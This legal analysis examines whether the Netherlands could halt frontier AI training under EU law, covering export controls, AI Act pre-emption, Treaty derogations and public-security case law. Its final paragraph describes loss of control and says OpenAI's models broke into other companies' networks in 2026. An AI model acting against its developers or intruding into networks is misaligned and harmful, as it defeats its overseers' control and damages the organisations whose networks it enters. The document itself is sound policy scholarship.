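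Annex IV includes stealth technology, equipment for breaking encryption and most nuclear items, but its headings do not appear to cover ordinary AI processors or the weights of a general-purpose model. The main list, Annex I, changes more often. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* reports that the 2025 update added some advanced computing circuits, and Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that some of that year's changes also affect Annex IV. A single member state cannot add items to either list, because the Commission amends them for the whole Union.

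For items outside Annex IV, a state may require a licence for a transfer within the Union only when three conditions are met. The exporter or the authorities must know that the final destination is outside the Union, exporting the items there must require a licence, and the items must not be due for processing on the way. The Netherlands could use this exception against a developer that sent listed processors through Finland to Singapore, but not against one that installed them in Kajaani.

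The halting state has more power over a shipment to Norway, which is outside the Union's customs territory. The regulation lets a member state control exports of dual-use items outside the common list for reasons of public security. But the EEA Agreement also restricts export bans, so the Netherlands would still have to justify the measure.

### Forbidding companies and residents to train abroad

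If the government cannot keep the checkpoint in the country, it might try to control the people who use it. Apart from a list of exceptions, Dutch criminal law applies to what a Dutch national does abroad only if the act is also a crime there. Training would remain legal in Finland, so the Dutch parliament would have to expressly extend the halt to Dutch nationals abroad.

*Alpine Investments* (C-384/93), the case on the Dutch cold-calling ban, gives the government its best argument. The Court rejected the objection that another state might have milder rules. It reasoned that the Netherlands was well placed to regulate calls to clients abroad because the broker made them from Dutch territory. An engineer in Amsterdam who remotely runs a cluster in Finland is in a similar position, so the government could argue that it is regulating work done in the Netherlands.

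The comparison is weaker in other respects. The broker could still advertise, write to potential clients and telephone anyone who had agreed in writing to receive calls. The ban also covered only one kind of investment, about which the authorities had already received complaints. A worldwide training ban would leave a developer no other way to make its product. And if the engineers moved to Finland, the government could no longer argue that the activity took place on its own territory.

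*Alpine Investments* also predates the 2018 regulation that bans data localisation. The cold-calling rule was justified by the aim of protecting the financial sector's reputation, which is not a matter of public security. A ban on training in Finland appears to hinder data processing in another member state, and if the regulation covers it, public security is the only possible justification. The government could reply that the regulation targets rules that favour one location over another, whereas its ban treats Amsterdam and Finland alike. The preamble gives this reply some support, since it describes the problem as requirements to locate data in a particular territory. But the regulation's definition is worded more broadly, and a developer would rely on that.

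Germany's experience with stem cells shows how such a rule can work. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 prohibited importing or using human embryonic stem cells without a permit, and allowed permits only for cells obtained before 1 January 2002. General German criminal law also covers people who assist from Germany in an act abroad, even if the act is legal there, and officials, including many German professors, who act abroad in connection with their duties. Researchers therefore feared up to three years in prison for joining foreign projects that used newer cells.

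In 2008 the German parliament moved the cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the offence to cells located in Germany. It did so to remove the risk for researchers in international projects, and no ruling of the Court of Justice had required the change. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether EU law permits such rules. It suggests that such rules can deter people who want to keep a career at home, and that a government's own scientists may press it to give them up.

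A ban on training by Dutch companies would also not apply to the developer's French subsidiary, because it is a French company. The Netherlands could forbid the Dutch parent from licensing its model to the subsidiary, financing its training or lending it staff. That might stop a subsidiary that depends entirely on its parent, but it would come too late if the subsidiary already had the checkpoint and its own engineers and money.

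Dutch inspectors have no powers in Finland. Dutch authorities could ask Finland to search a data centre or surrender a suspect, but under the EU's rules on criminal cooperation Finland may generally refuse if the conduct is not a crime under Finnish law. The Netherlands could still fine the parent company and seize its Dutch assets. A training ban would therefore have more effect on developers that want to keep a substantial business in the Netherlands than on those prepared to leave altogether.

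### Refusing the finished model

Suppose the developer completes the model in Finland and offers it to Dutch users over the internet. The E-Commerce Directive (2000/31/EC) covers services that companies normally provide for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the user's request, which includes most access to AI models. Under the country-of-origin rule in Article 3, the state where the provider is established supervises the service, and other member states may not restrict it for reasons within the field the directive coordinates.

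Under the directive, a provider is established where it actually carries on its business for an indefinite period, and having servers in a country is not enough. A developer that rents servers in Finland but runs its business from Amsterdam is still a Dutch provider, and the Netherlands may regulate its service as the home state. To benefit from the country-of-origin rule, the developer must offer the model through a genuine business in Finland or another member state.

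If it does, the Netherlands can restrict the service only under the exception in Article 3(4). The government must:

1. rely on public policy, public health, public security or consumer protection;
2. act against a given service that harms one of these interests or presents a serious and grave risk to it;
3. keep the measure proportionate;
4. first ask the home state to act, and find that it has not done so or has done too little;
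5. notify the Commission and the home state of its intention.

In urgent cases the government may skip the last two steps, but it must then notify the measure as soon as possible and explain the urgency. The Commission examines the measure and can ask the government to withdraw it.

To meet these conditions, Dutch officials would need evidence that the finished service threatens people in the Netherlands, for example because it helps users carry out serious cyberattacks. It would not be enough that the developer had trained the model during a Dutch halt. If the government had ordered the halt mainly because it feared accidents during training, it might have few arguments against a model whose training had finished safely.

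*Google Ireland* (C-376/22, 2023) rules out the more convenient approach of passing one general law for all providers. Austria had passed a law that required large communication platforms to set up procedures for handling illegal content, wherever the providers were established. Google, Meta and TikTok, all operating through Irish companies, argued that the law could not apply to them. The Court agreed, holding that a measure against a "given" service does not include a general rule for a whole category of services. Otherwise, each state could regulate providers from all the others, which would defeat the purpose of the country-of-origin rule.

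By the same reasoning, a Dutch law that closed the market to all models trained during the halt could not apply to services from Finnish providers. The government would have to make a separate decision for each one. That may be manageable while only a few companies make frontier models, but much less manageable if hundreds of companies build their own services on one model.

The government might argue that the developer moved only to evade the halt. The directive's preamble accepts that a state may act against a provider that directs all or most of its activity to that state's territory but established itself elsewhere to avoid that state's law. For a similar exception in the law on goods, the European Commission cites *DocMorris* (2003), in which the Court denied the usual protection for imports to products exported solely to be re-imported to get around a national rule. Both exceptions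 would fit a case against a small developer that served mainly Dutch customers. A company that sold its model throughout Europe could show that it had other reasons to be in Finland and directed most of its business outside the Netherlands.

### How Italy acted alone against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A member state can act more freely against a provider that has no base in the Union. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It alleged that the company had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access on 28 April, after improving its privacy information and giving users more ways to object.

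Data protection falls outside the E-Commerce Directive's country-of-origin rule, so the Garante did not need the Directive's exception. Under the GDPR's comparable system, the authority in the member state where a company has its main establishment normally leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no establishment in the Union in March 2023, so each national authority could act on its own territory.

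In February 2024, OpenAI's Irish company took over responsibility for its European users' data. After that, Italy could normally order a halt to OpenAI's processing only in cases that mainly affected people in Italy, or under an urgency procedure that limits such orders to three months. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI's conduct before the move, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The Garante also sent the file to the Irish authority, which would deal with any infringements that had continued after the move.

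The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 it asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they had used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days after its request, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website stayed accessible for some time. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so other companies could run it on their own machines without sending data to China.

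Both orders rested on privacy law, and neither gives a state a general power to reject a model because of how dangerous it is or where the developer trained it. They do show that it matters when a developer establishes itself in the EU. The Netherlands would find it easier to shut out a California developer with no European company than one with a working subsidiary in Dublin or Helsinki, but the California developer could remove much of that disadvantage by setting up such a subsidiary before launching the model.

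Even a lawful refusal would cost most developers little. The Netherlands has about 18 million of the EU's 450 million people, so a developer that lost every Dutch customer could still offer its model to about 96% of the EU's population.

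## What the AI Act and other EU legislation leave to national law

The Netherlands can lawfully halt AI training, or stop developers from evading a halt, only if it still has the power to legislate on AI training. EU legislation can take that power away, which lawyers call pre-emption. If the AI Act already settles what developers may train, a Dutch judge would have to set the halt aside, however serious the danger was.

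The developer's lawyers would begin with recital 1 of the Act, according to which the regulation prevents member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. Training is part of development, and nothing in the Act authorises a national halt. Smuha (2025) likewise writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the EU harmonised the requirements because it feared member states would otherwise answer public concern about AI with diverging national rules.

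### The legal weight of recital 1

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede a law's articles and explain its aims. They are not legally binding. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites *Casa Fleischhandels* (215/88, 1989), in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may help a judge interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998), the Court added that nobody can rely on a law's preamble, which contains the recitals, to depart from its articles.

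The developer therefore needs support from an article, but no article of the Act repeats the sentence in recital 1. Other EU laws do contain such a clause in an article, as the GDPR does for the movement of personal data. Article 1(2) of the AI Act lists what the regulation covers, including rules for marketing, putting into service and using AI systems, and rules for marketing general-purpose AI models, but it does not list development.

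Article 2(11) lets member states keep or adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to workers, and Articles 5(5) and 26(10) let them adopt stricter laws on certain uses of remote biometric identification. The developer can argue that if states need permission for these rules, they may not add stricter rules elsewhere. This argument is sound for matters that the Act regulates, but it does not settle whether training is one of them.

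### The case that the Act rules out a halt

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's main effect is to displace national power over AI. On this very broad reading, the Act occupies almost the whole field of AI systems but imposes obligations on only a fraction of them, so most systems are free of both EU and national requirements. If so, a government could not defend a halt by pointing out that the Act has no rule on the subject, because the legislature may have intended there to be none.

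Recital 9 leaves some room for national law, but little for a halt on AI training. It preserves national laws that limit the use of AI systems if those laws fall outside the Act's scope or pursue legitimate aims other than the Act's own. Its examples are laws on labour and the protection of minors that are not specific to AI. A halt is specific to AI, and its aim overlaps with the Act's, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety and public security.

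The Act also applies during training. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should estimate the total number of operations before the main training run starts, because they plan their computing needs in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week period starts then, often months before the model exists.

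According to the same guidelines, a model's life cycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general capabilities. From that point, the Commission expects developers of models with systemic risk to continuously assess and reduce those risks. A Dutch order to stop the run would therefore intervene in a process that the Commission already regards as subject to EU safety obligations. The guidelines do not bind the Court, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

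The developer's other main argument concerns enforcement. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the obligations on general-purpose models, and a national authority may only ask it to act. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the Commission has had its enforcement powers, including fines, since 2 August 2026. The developer could argue that letting each of 27 governments stop training would defeat the purpose of having a single supervisor.

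### The case that training lies outside the Act

The government would rely mainly on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI systems or models before a company markets them or puts them into service. This seems to cover ordinary training before release. The Act can hardly harmonise an activity to which it does not apply, and recital 9 preserves national law outside the Act's scope.

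It is uncertain how much of training the exclusion covers. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (December 2025), a summary of Pistillo's analysis, placed planning, experiments, pre-training and later refinement outside the Act. In the May 2026 version of the analysis, Pistillo concludes more cautiously that the exclusion could cover all or only some of these activities.

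The Commission's view of the life cycle is hard to reconcile with a broad exclusion. One possible reading is that the obligations apply only to a model that the developer eventually markets, but then also cover how the developer trained it. This reading explains the continuous risk assessment better than it explains the duty to notify, which can arise before anyone knows whether the model will reach the market. Even so, a duty to notify the Commission of a training run does not entitle the developer to carry it out, just as the duty to notify the Commission of a large merger does not entitle companies to merge.

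The exclusion may also end before training does. Pistillo reports that Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to use while the last stages of training continued. He argues that such internal use can put an AI system into service, and that the model inside it then counts as marketed. If he is right, the Act could apply to a model still in training. A halt on new runs would then be less likely to be pre-empted than one that interrupted a run when the developer's staff were already using early versions of the model.

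Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exclusion would seldom cover a commercial developer, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that the Act applies to researchers more often than they may assume. But the exclusion strengthens the government's position against a university that trains a model purely for science. Such a university may also have no free movement claim.

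The government could also argue from the difference between AI systems and models. Recital 1 concerns AI systems, and so does the claim in *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* that the Act fills the policy field. Training produces a model, which under recital 97 becomes a system only when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because the Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and a developer cannot build a chatbot without training or obtaining the model inside it.

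The difference matters more for specialised models. The European Commission considers that a model that can only play chess or simulate weather is not a general-purpose model, even if training it takes 10^24 operations. By the same reasoning, a large model that only designs proteins would fall outside the chapter on general-purpose models. A state that feared biological weapons could halt the training of such models without interfering with the Commission's exclusive powers.

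Those powers are also narrower than the developer suggests. Article 88 reserves to the Commission the enforcement of the Act's own obligations on general-purpose models, but a Dutch inspector enforcing a halt would be applying Dutch law. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run. The Commission might treat a pause as a way to reduce risk, but its explicit powers to restrict, withdraw and recall concern models on the market. If the Commission cannot order a halt, its exclusive powers are a weak reason to conclude that member states cannot order one either.

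### National security

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' competences concerning national security. A government that halted AI training under national security legislation could argue that the Act, however broad its other provisions, cannot prevent the halt.

The Court would examine a halt before accepting that it falls under national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020), France and other governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply when they required telecoms companies to retain customer data for national security. The Court held that a security purpose alone does not take a measure outside EU law, and it distinguished duties imposed on companies from activities that the state carries out itself. A halt would impose a duty on companies. Article 2(3) of the AI Act is worded more broadly than the privacy rule in that case, because it protects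 the states' competences "in any event", but the Court has not yet interpreted Article 2(3).

Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This would not cover a commercial model that the developer intends to sell to hospitals and banks. Even if the exclusion did apply, it would only remove the AI Act from the case, and the government would still have to justify the halt under the Treaty freedoms.

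### The 2026 amendments and the missing guidance

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not settle the dispute. It left the exclusions for research and national security unchanged, along with Articles 52, 88 and 93. It also banned systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to marketing, putting into service and use, and according to a recital, it should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities to generate images. The government could cite this to argue that the EU regulates products and leaves their development alone, while the developer could cite it to argue that the EU deliberately keeps development free.

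The amendments do reduce national power over finished systems. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, only the Commission's AI Office can now enforce the Act against that company, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A national authority that suspects an infringement can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

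In the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its proposal for these amendments, the European Commission promised to prioritise guidance on the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, reports that companies and other interested parties have asked for this guidance. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any.

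The Act's wording favours the government if the halt covers only training before release. Such a halt also leaves the market for finished models open, because Dutch customers could still buy a model trained in Finland. But the Court often interprets EU legislation in the light of its purpose, and recital 1 expressly includes development in the Act's purpose. So there is a real risk that the Act pre-empts such a halt, especially for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The risk is much greater for a Dutch ban on selling models trained elsewhere during the halt, because the Act harmonises the marketing of general-purpose models.

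### Asking the Commission for permission

If a court found that the Act does cover training, the Netherlands could still apply to the Commission for permission to depart from it. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 TFEU, the Treaty's general power to harmonise national laws for the internal market. Paragraphs 4 to 10 of that article govern departures, and they are much more favourable to existing national rules than to new ones.

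| | Keeping an existing rule (paragraph 4) | Introducing a new rule (paragraph 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted grounds | public security, health and the other grounds in Article 36 TFEU; the environment; the working environment | the environment; the working environment |
| New scientific evidence | not required | required |
| A problem specific to the state | not required | required, and it must have arisen after the EU measure |

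No member state had a halt when the EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, so a Dutch halt would be a new rule under paragraph 5, which does not include public security among its grounds. The Court explained why the Treaty treats new rules differently from existing ones in *Denmark v Commission* (C-3/00, 2003), a case about Danish limits on nitrites and sulphites in food. The EU legislature can take existing national rules into account when it harmonises a subject, but it cannot do this for rules that do not exist yet. New rules therefore endanger harmonisation more, and the Treaty accepts fewer reasons for them.

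The government could try to present the halt as environmental policy, because training consumes large amounts of electricity and water. It would need new scientific evidence of an environmental problem that is specific to the Netherlands and arose after June 2024. It would also have to explain why data centres could keep using the same electricity to run finished models. Protecting the working environment is no more promising as a ground, because the danger that would prompt a halt is not mainly to the developer's own staff.

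The application itself would proceed as follows:

1. The government sends the Commission the draft rule with its reasons and evidence.
2. The Commission has six months to approve or reject it. It must check that the rule is not arbitrary discrimination, a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the internal market.
3. If the matter is complex and there is no danger to human health, the Commission may extend the period by up to six months.
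4. If the Commission does not decide in time, the Treaty treats the rule as approved.

The state cannot apply the rule until the Commission approves it, as the Court held in *Kortas* (C-319/97, 1999), a Swedish case about a food colouring. The wording of paragraph 5 is consistent with this, since it refers to rules that a government plans to introduce. A developer could start and finish a 90-day training run within the first six months.

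If the Commission approves a national rule, paragraph 7 requires it to examine immediately whether to propose a change to the EU legislation. Paragraph 8 requires a similar examination when a state reports a specific public health problem in a harmonised field. A government that feared engineered pandemics could use paragraph 8 to raise this with the Commission, but could not act alone under it. Under paragraph 9, the Commission or another member state can go directly to the Court if it believes a state is misusing these powers.

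Applying under paragraph 5 also has a tactical drawback, because the government would seem to concede that the AI Act covers training. It could weaken that concession by stating that it applied only as a precaution, but a developer would still quote the application in court.

A state could benefit from acting early. If the Act does not cover training today, and the Netherlands lawfully introduces a halt before the EU harmonises the rules on training, the halt would be an existing rule. The Netherlands could then apply to keep it on public security grounds under paragraph 4.

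Paragraph 10 requires harmonising legislation to include, where appropriate, a safeguard clause that lets states take provisional measures under EU supervision for non-economic reasons, including public security. The AI Act has procedures of this kind for AI systems. Under Article 79, a national authority can provisionally restrict a system that presents a risk if the company does not correct the problem, and the Commission reviews the measure if it or another state objects. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, where the corrective powers belong to the Commission. A state usually cannot fill such a gap by pointing to an emergency. *Emergency in the Legal Reasoning of the Court of Justice* (Bellenghi) finds no explicit doctrine of emergency in the case law, and the Court rejected a French argument based on emergency in *UFC – Que choisir* (C-407/21, 2023).

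### How states fared with genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are the best-known test of these rules. In 2003 Austria notified the Commission of a draft law from the province of Upper Austria banning GM seeds and the release of GM animals. The EU had harmonised the release of GM organisms two years earlier, so paragraph 5 applied. Austria submitted a scientific report and argued that, in a region of small farms, organic and conventional farmers could not keep their crops free of GM material.

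The Commission consulted the European Food Safety Authority, which found no new evidence in the report and no proof that Upper Austria had unusual ecosystems. The Commission rejected the ban in September 2003, noting that small farms exist in every member state. Austria and the province lost in the lower EU court in 2005 and in the Court of Justice in 2007 (C-439/05 P and C-454/05 P). All the conditions in paragraph 5 must be met, so the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act before science has settled a risk, could not make up for a missing one.

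A halt to AI training would have the same difficulty meeting the requirement that the problem be specific to one member state. The dangers a government would probably cite, such as a model that escapes control or helps design a weapon, threaten all 27 states. The more serious and general the danger, the harder it would be for the Netherlands to show that the problem is specific to it.

*Fidenato* (C-111/16, 2017) arose from an Italian ban on growing MON 810, a GM maize that the EU had authorised. In 2013 Italy asked the Commission for emergency measures against the maize. The Commission saw no urgency, and Italy banned cultivation itself. Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers planted the maize anyway and were prosecuted. A safeguard clause in EU food law allowed a state to take interim measures after the Commission had failed to act, but only if the product was evidently likely to pose a serious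 risk to health or the environment. The Court held that Italy could not use the precautionary principle to relax that condition.

The AI Act gives states no such clause for models, so *Fidenato* is mainly a warning about what evidence the Court might require if the EU added one. The Court stressed that GM food goes through a full scientific assessment before the EU authorises it, which leaves less uncertainty for a precautionary ban to address. By contrast, no EU body approves a frontier model before a developer trains it, so a government could argue that precaution should carry more weight.

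The governments that opposed GM crops eventually got the law changed. Directive (EU) 2015/412 let a state ask a company, through the Commission, to exclude its territory from an authorisation to grow a crop. If the company refused, the state could restrict cultivation for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. Those reasons could not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk, and authorised seeds and products could still circulate. By October 2015, 17 member states, including the Netherlands, Italy and Austria, had used a transitional version of the opt-out, as had regions of Belgium and the United Kingdom.

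An equivalent for AI would let a state opt out of hosting training but require it to admit models from elsewhere. This would remove the risk of pre-emption but would not prevent relocation. It would need a Commission proposal and approval from Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. The directive on GM crops came twelve years after Austria's application.

### What the Services Directive adds

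Other EU legislation might settle the matter if the AI Act does not. The Services Directive (2006/123/EC) covers most commercial services. It excludes listed sectors such as transport, healthcare and financial services, but AI training is not on the list. The directive clearly covers a company that rents out servers or trains a model to a customer's order. It less clearly covers a developer that trains a model for its own later use, because the developer does not sell the training itself.

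Article 16 protects a provider that is established in one member state and temporarily offers services in another. If a Finnish company came to Amsterdam to train a model for a Dutch bank, the Netherlands could restrict its work only for reasons of public policy, public security, public health or environmental protection. The government could not restrict that company for the wider reasons that the case law allows, such as the one accepted for the cold-calling ban in *Alpine Investments*. It would therefore do best to base the whole halt on public security from the start, so that the same justification covers both Dutch and visiting companies.

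Under Article 19, a state may not impose requirements, such as a permit, that restrict a customer's use of a service from a provider in another member state. A Dutch rule that forbade the Amsterdam developer to rent servers in Finland for training would probably conflict with it.

For companies established in the halting state, the directive prohibits some requirements outright, such as conditions based on shareholders' nationality. It allows others, including permit schemes and limits on the number or location of providers, if they do not discriminate, serve an overriding reason in the public interest and are proportionate. A halt that allowed training only with a ministry's permission would be a permit scheme. Under Article 9, the government would have to show that checks after training had started would come too late, which is plausible if the danger can arise during the run. A complete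 ban does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so a court might test it against the Treaty instead.

The choice of form matters because these rules also apply within a single country. *Visser* (C-360/15 and C-31/16, 2018) concerned a zoning rule in the Dutch town of Appingedam that allowed only shops selling bulky goods, such as furniture, in an area outside the centre. A Dutch property company wanted to let a building there to a shoe and clothing chain. The Court held that retail is a service, that the zoning rule was a territorial restriction, and that the directive's rules on establishment apply even when every relevant fact lies in one member state.

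After *Visser*, even a purely Dutch start-up that cannot rely on the Treaty freedoms could challenge a permit scheme under the directive. The Court accepted that keeping the town centre alive could be a good reason for Appingedam's rule, but left the national court to decide whether the rule was proportionate. The Dutch Council of State then required the town to support the rule with specific data, and upheld the rule only in 2019.

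## Public security and the proportionality test

Even if EU legislation leaves the Netherlands free to regulate AI training, the halt must have an accepted ground and be proportionate. The Court of Justice has never applied this test to AI, but its rulings on oil, laser games and pandemic travel show what judges would ask.

### The grounds a government can name

The Treaty lists separate grounds for each freedom:

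| Article | Freedom | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | goods | public morality, public policy, public security, health and life of humans, animals or plants, national treasures, industrial and commercial property |
| 45(3) | workers | public policy, public security, public health |
| 52(1) | establishment | public policy, public security, public health |
| 62 | services | the same as for establishment |
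| 65(1)(b) | capital | public policy, public security, and enforcing national law on matters such as tax and banking supervision |

"Public policy" here means the basic rules and values of a society, not whatever the government has decided to do. Articles 36 and 65 add that a measure must not be a means of arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction. Article 52 mentions only special treatment for foreign nationals, but the Court also accepts its grounds as justification for rules that apply to everyone.

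For non-discriminatory measures, the overriding reasons recognised in case law include protecting consumers, workers, creditors and the environment, as well as road safety and the reputation of the financial sector. The list is open, so a government could propose "the safe development of AI" as a new reason. Public security is the safer basis, and a government could add public health where the danger is to human life. It could not avoid the proportionality test by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each state but does not by itself exempt the state from EU law.

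### What counts as a serious enough threat

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) stated the usual rule in *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris* (2000). A state may rely on public policy or public security only against "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". States can decide what their own security requires, but the Court interprets these grounds strictly because they are exceptions to a basic freedom.

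The CJEU's *Commission v Hungary* (2026) repeats a stricter version in which the threat must also be "present". Hungary had set reference prices for sand, gravel and cement, and charged certain large producers 90% of any excess over those prices. The fee applied to four of the 340 companies in the sector, three of them foreign-owned. Hungary argued that it did not have to prove a shortage, because signs that supplies might be at risk were enough to justify early action. The Court replied that a mere "likelihood" of a threat is neither genuine nor present. It also repeated that the state must prove its case with specific evidence and an analysis of why the measure is suitable and necessary.

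This precedent makes it harder for a government to justify halting AI training, because much of the case for a halt concerns harm that has not yet happened.

The Court has taken a broader view of which interests are fundamental. In *Tsakouridis* (C-145/09, 2010), on the expulsion of a convicted drug dealer from Germany, it held that public security covers internal and external security. Threats to state institutions, essential public services or the survival of the population can affect public security, as can a serious disturbance to foreign relations.

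Purely economic aims cannot justify a restriction. In the 2026 judgment the CJEU rejected Hungary's aims of reviving the economy and protecting its main sectors, although it accepts economic reasons that serve a wider public interest. If a Dutch minister defended a halt as a way to give European developers time to catch up with American ones, that justification would probably fail. Preventing cyberattacks on the payment system would not be a purely economic aim, even though much of the damage from such attacks would be financial.

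### Three cases that states won

*Campus Oil* (72/83, 1984) is the classic example of a successful public security defence. Ireland required oil importers to buy up to 35% of their needs from a state-owned refinery, at prices based on the refinery's costs. Quimbee's *Campus Oil v. Minister for Industry and Energy* summarises Ireland's argument that it needed the rule to keep oil-refining capacity on its own territory. The Court accepted this because a country's institutions, essential services and even the survival of its inhabitants depend on oil. A German case note, *Campus Oil Limited*, stresses that the Court relied on the existence of the state and not on economic considerations.

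The Court allowed Ireland to impose the purchases only if the refinery could not sell its products at competitive prices, and only up to the minimum needed to secure supply in a crisis. Existing European rules on oil shortages did not prevent Ireland from acting, because they did not guarantee its supply. A Dutch government could cite this reasoning if a developer argued that the European Commission already supervises frontier models.

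*Omega* (C-36/02, 2004) concerned a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players shot at each other with laser guns supplied by a British company. The police authority banned games that simulated killing people because it considered them an affront to human dignity, which the German constitution protects. The ban restricted the import of a British service, and the game was lawful in the United Kingdom. The Court upheld the ban. Other member states did not have to share Germany's view of how to protect dignity, and the ban was proportionate because it covered only the version of the game in which players fired at people.

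The third case is *NORDIC INFO* (C-128/22, 2023). In July 2020 Belgium banned non-essential travel to countries it had coded red for COVID-19 infections, which for a few days included Sweden. A travel agency cancelled its Swedish summer trips and sued Belgium for its losses. According to the Court's press release, *COVID-19* (2023), a state may impose such a ban in a pandemic if the rules set out the reasons for it and are clear, precise, non-discriminatory, proportionate and open to challenge. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's database entry, *CJEU Case C-128/22 / Judgment* (2023), describes the Belgian rules as measures of general application. Belgium did not have to show that any particular traveller was infected. Dąbrowska-Kłosińska, in *EU Court of Justice on Travel Bans and Border Controls*, calls the ruling deferential to national powers.

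### Four cases that states lost

*Église de Scientologie* (C-54/99, 2000) concerned a French law that required prior authorisation for any direct foreign investment that might threaten public policy, public health or public security. The Court accepted that a state may need to stop dangerous investments in advance, because capital is hard to identify and block once it has entered the country. But the law did not explain which investments were dangerous, so investors could not know when they had to apply. The Court ruled against France on legal certainty, without examining whether there was a threat.

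The same reasoning would both help and constrain a government that required permits for AI training. Once a developer has copied a model's weights, officials can hardly find and remove every copy, which is a good argument for checking in advance. However, a law that required a permit for "training that may endanger public security" would have the same flaw as the French rule. In the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-567/07* (2009), a Dutch housing corporation needed the minister's consent to build across the border in Belgium, and the Court required the criteria for consent to be objective, non-discriminatory and known in advance.

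*Albore* (C-423/98, 2000) began when two Germans bought property on the Italian island of Ischia, in what the CJEU's *Alfredo Albore* (2000) calls an area of military importance. Foreigners needed official authorisation to buy there, but Italians did not. Italy cited the defence of its territory. The Court held that a general reference to defence could not justify discrimination by nationality. Italy would have to show, for each area, that equal treatment would expose its military interests to real, specific and serious risks that milder procedures could not counter. Agence Europe's *Discrimination over access to property for reasons of "national territorial defence"* (2000) says the ruling requires "real proof". A halt that applied only to American or Chinese developers would have to meet the same test if it covered their European subsidiaries.

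Hungary lost the other two cases. In *Xella* (C-106/22, 2023), a minister had blocked a Hungarian company with German, Luxembourg and Bermudan parents from buying a gravel, sand and clay quarry because he feared that the local construction sector would run short of materials. According to the Court's press release, *The objective of ensuring the supply of gravel, sand and clay* (2023), supplying builders with gravel, unlike supplying petroleum, telecommunications and energy, is not a fundamental interest of society. The Court also doubted that the sale posed any serious threat. The buyer already took about 90% of the quarry's output.

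*Commission v Hungary* (C-499/23, 2025) concerned a 2021 Hungarian decree on exports of building materials. Exporters had to notify the minister of each sale, and the state could then buy the goods. Those who failed to do so could be fined up to 40% of the goods' value. When the European Commission challenged the decree in court, Hungary argued that it was protecting supplies for critical infrastructure. Hungary lost because it had not shown that the scarcity of these materials was a genuine and sufficiently serious threat.

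The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 6 February 2025*, the advisory opinion in that case, found further faults in the decree. The decree applied to exports but not to domestic sales of the same materials, so it did not pursue its aim consistently. It also did not specify when the state could use its right to buy. A simple duty to report data, with narrower powers in case of a shortage, would have restricted trade less. Hungary had also argued that the decree must be working, because no shortage had ever forced the state to buy anything. A government defending a halt might make the same argument, citing the absence of accidents as proof of success.

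Each winning state protected something that judges readily recognised as vital or fundamental, and each could explain the scope of its measure. The German order did not cover other laser games, and the Irish rule was lawful only up to the minimum supply. The winning states had no better proof of the scale of the danger than the losing states did. Germany filed no statistics on laser games, and Belgium acted when much about the virus was unknown. The losing states asked the Court to accept a link without proof, between gravel and national security in one case and between a German buyer and the defence of Ischia in another.

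### Which AI dangers fit the test

Cyberattacks fit the public security ground best, because a model that can help attackers shut down hospitals, power grids or payment systems threatens the essential public services mentioned in *Tsakouridis*. Biological misuse, in which a model helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, threatens the survival of the population and also falls under the public health ground. A government could easily show that either interest is fundamental.

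Loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, is harder to present to a court because the term covers very different events. A government that cited only human extinction could expect a long argument among experts about how likely it is. It could make a more conventional case by describing what an uncontrolled system might do, such as break into other companies' networks, as OpenAI's models did in 2026.

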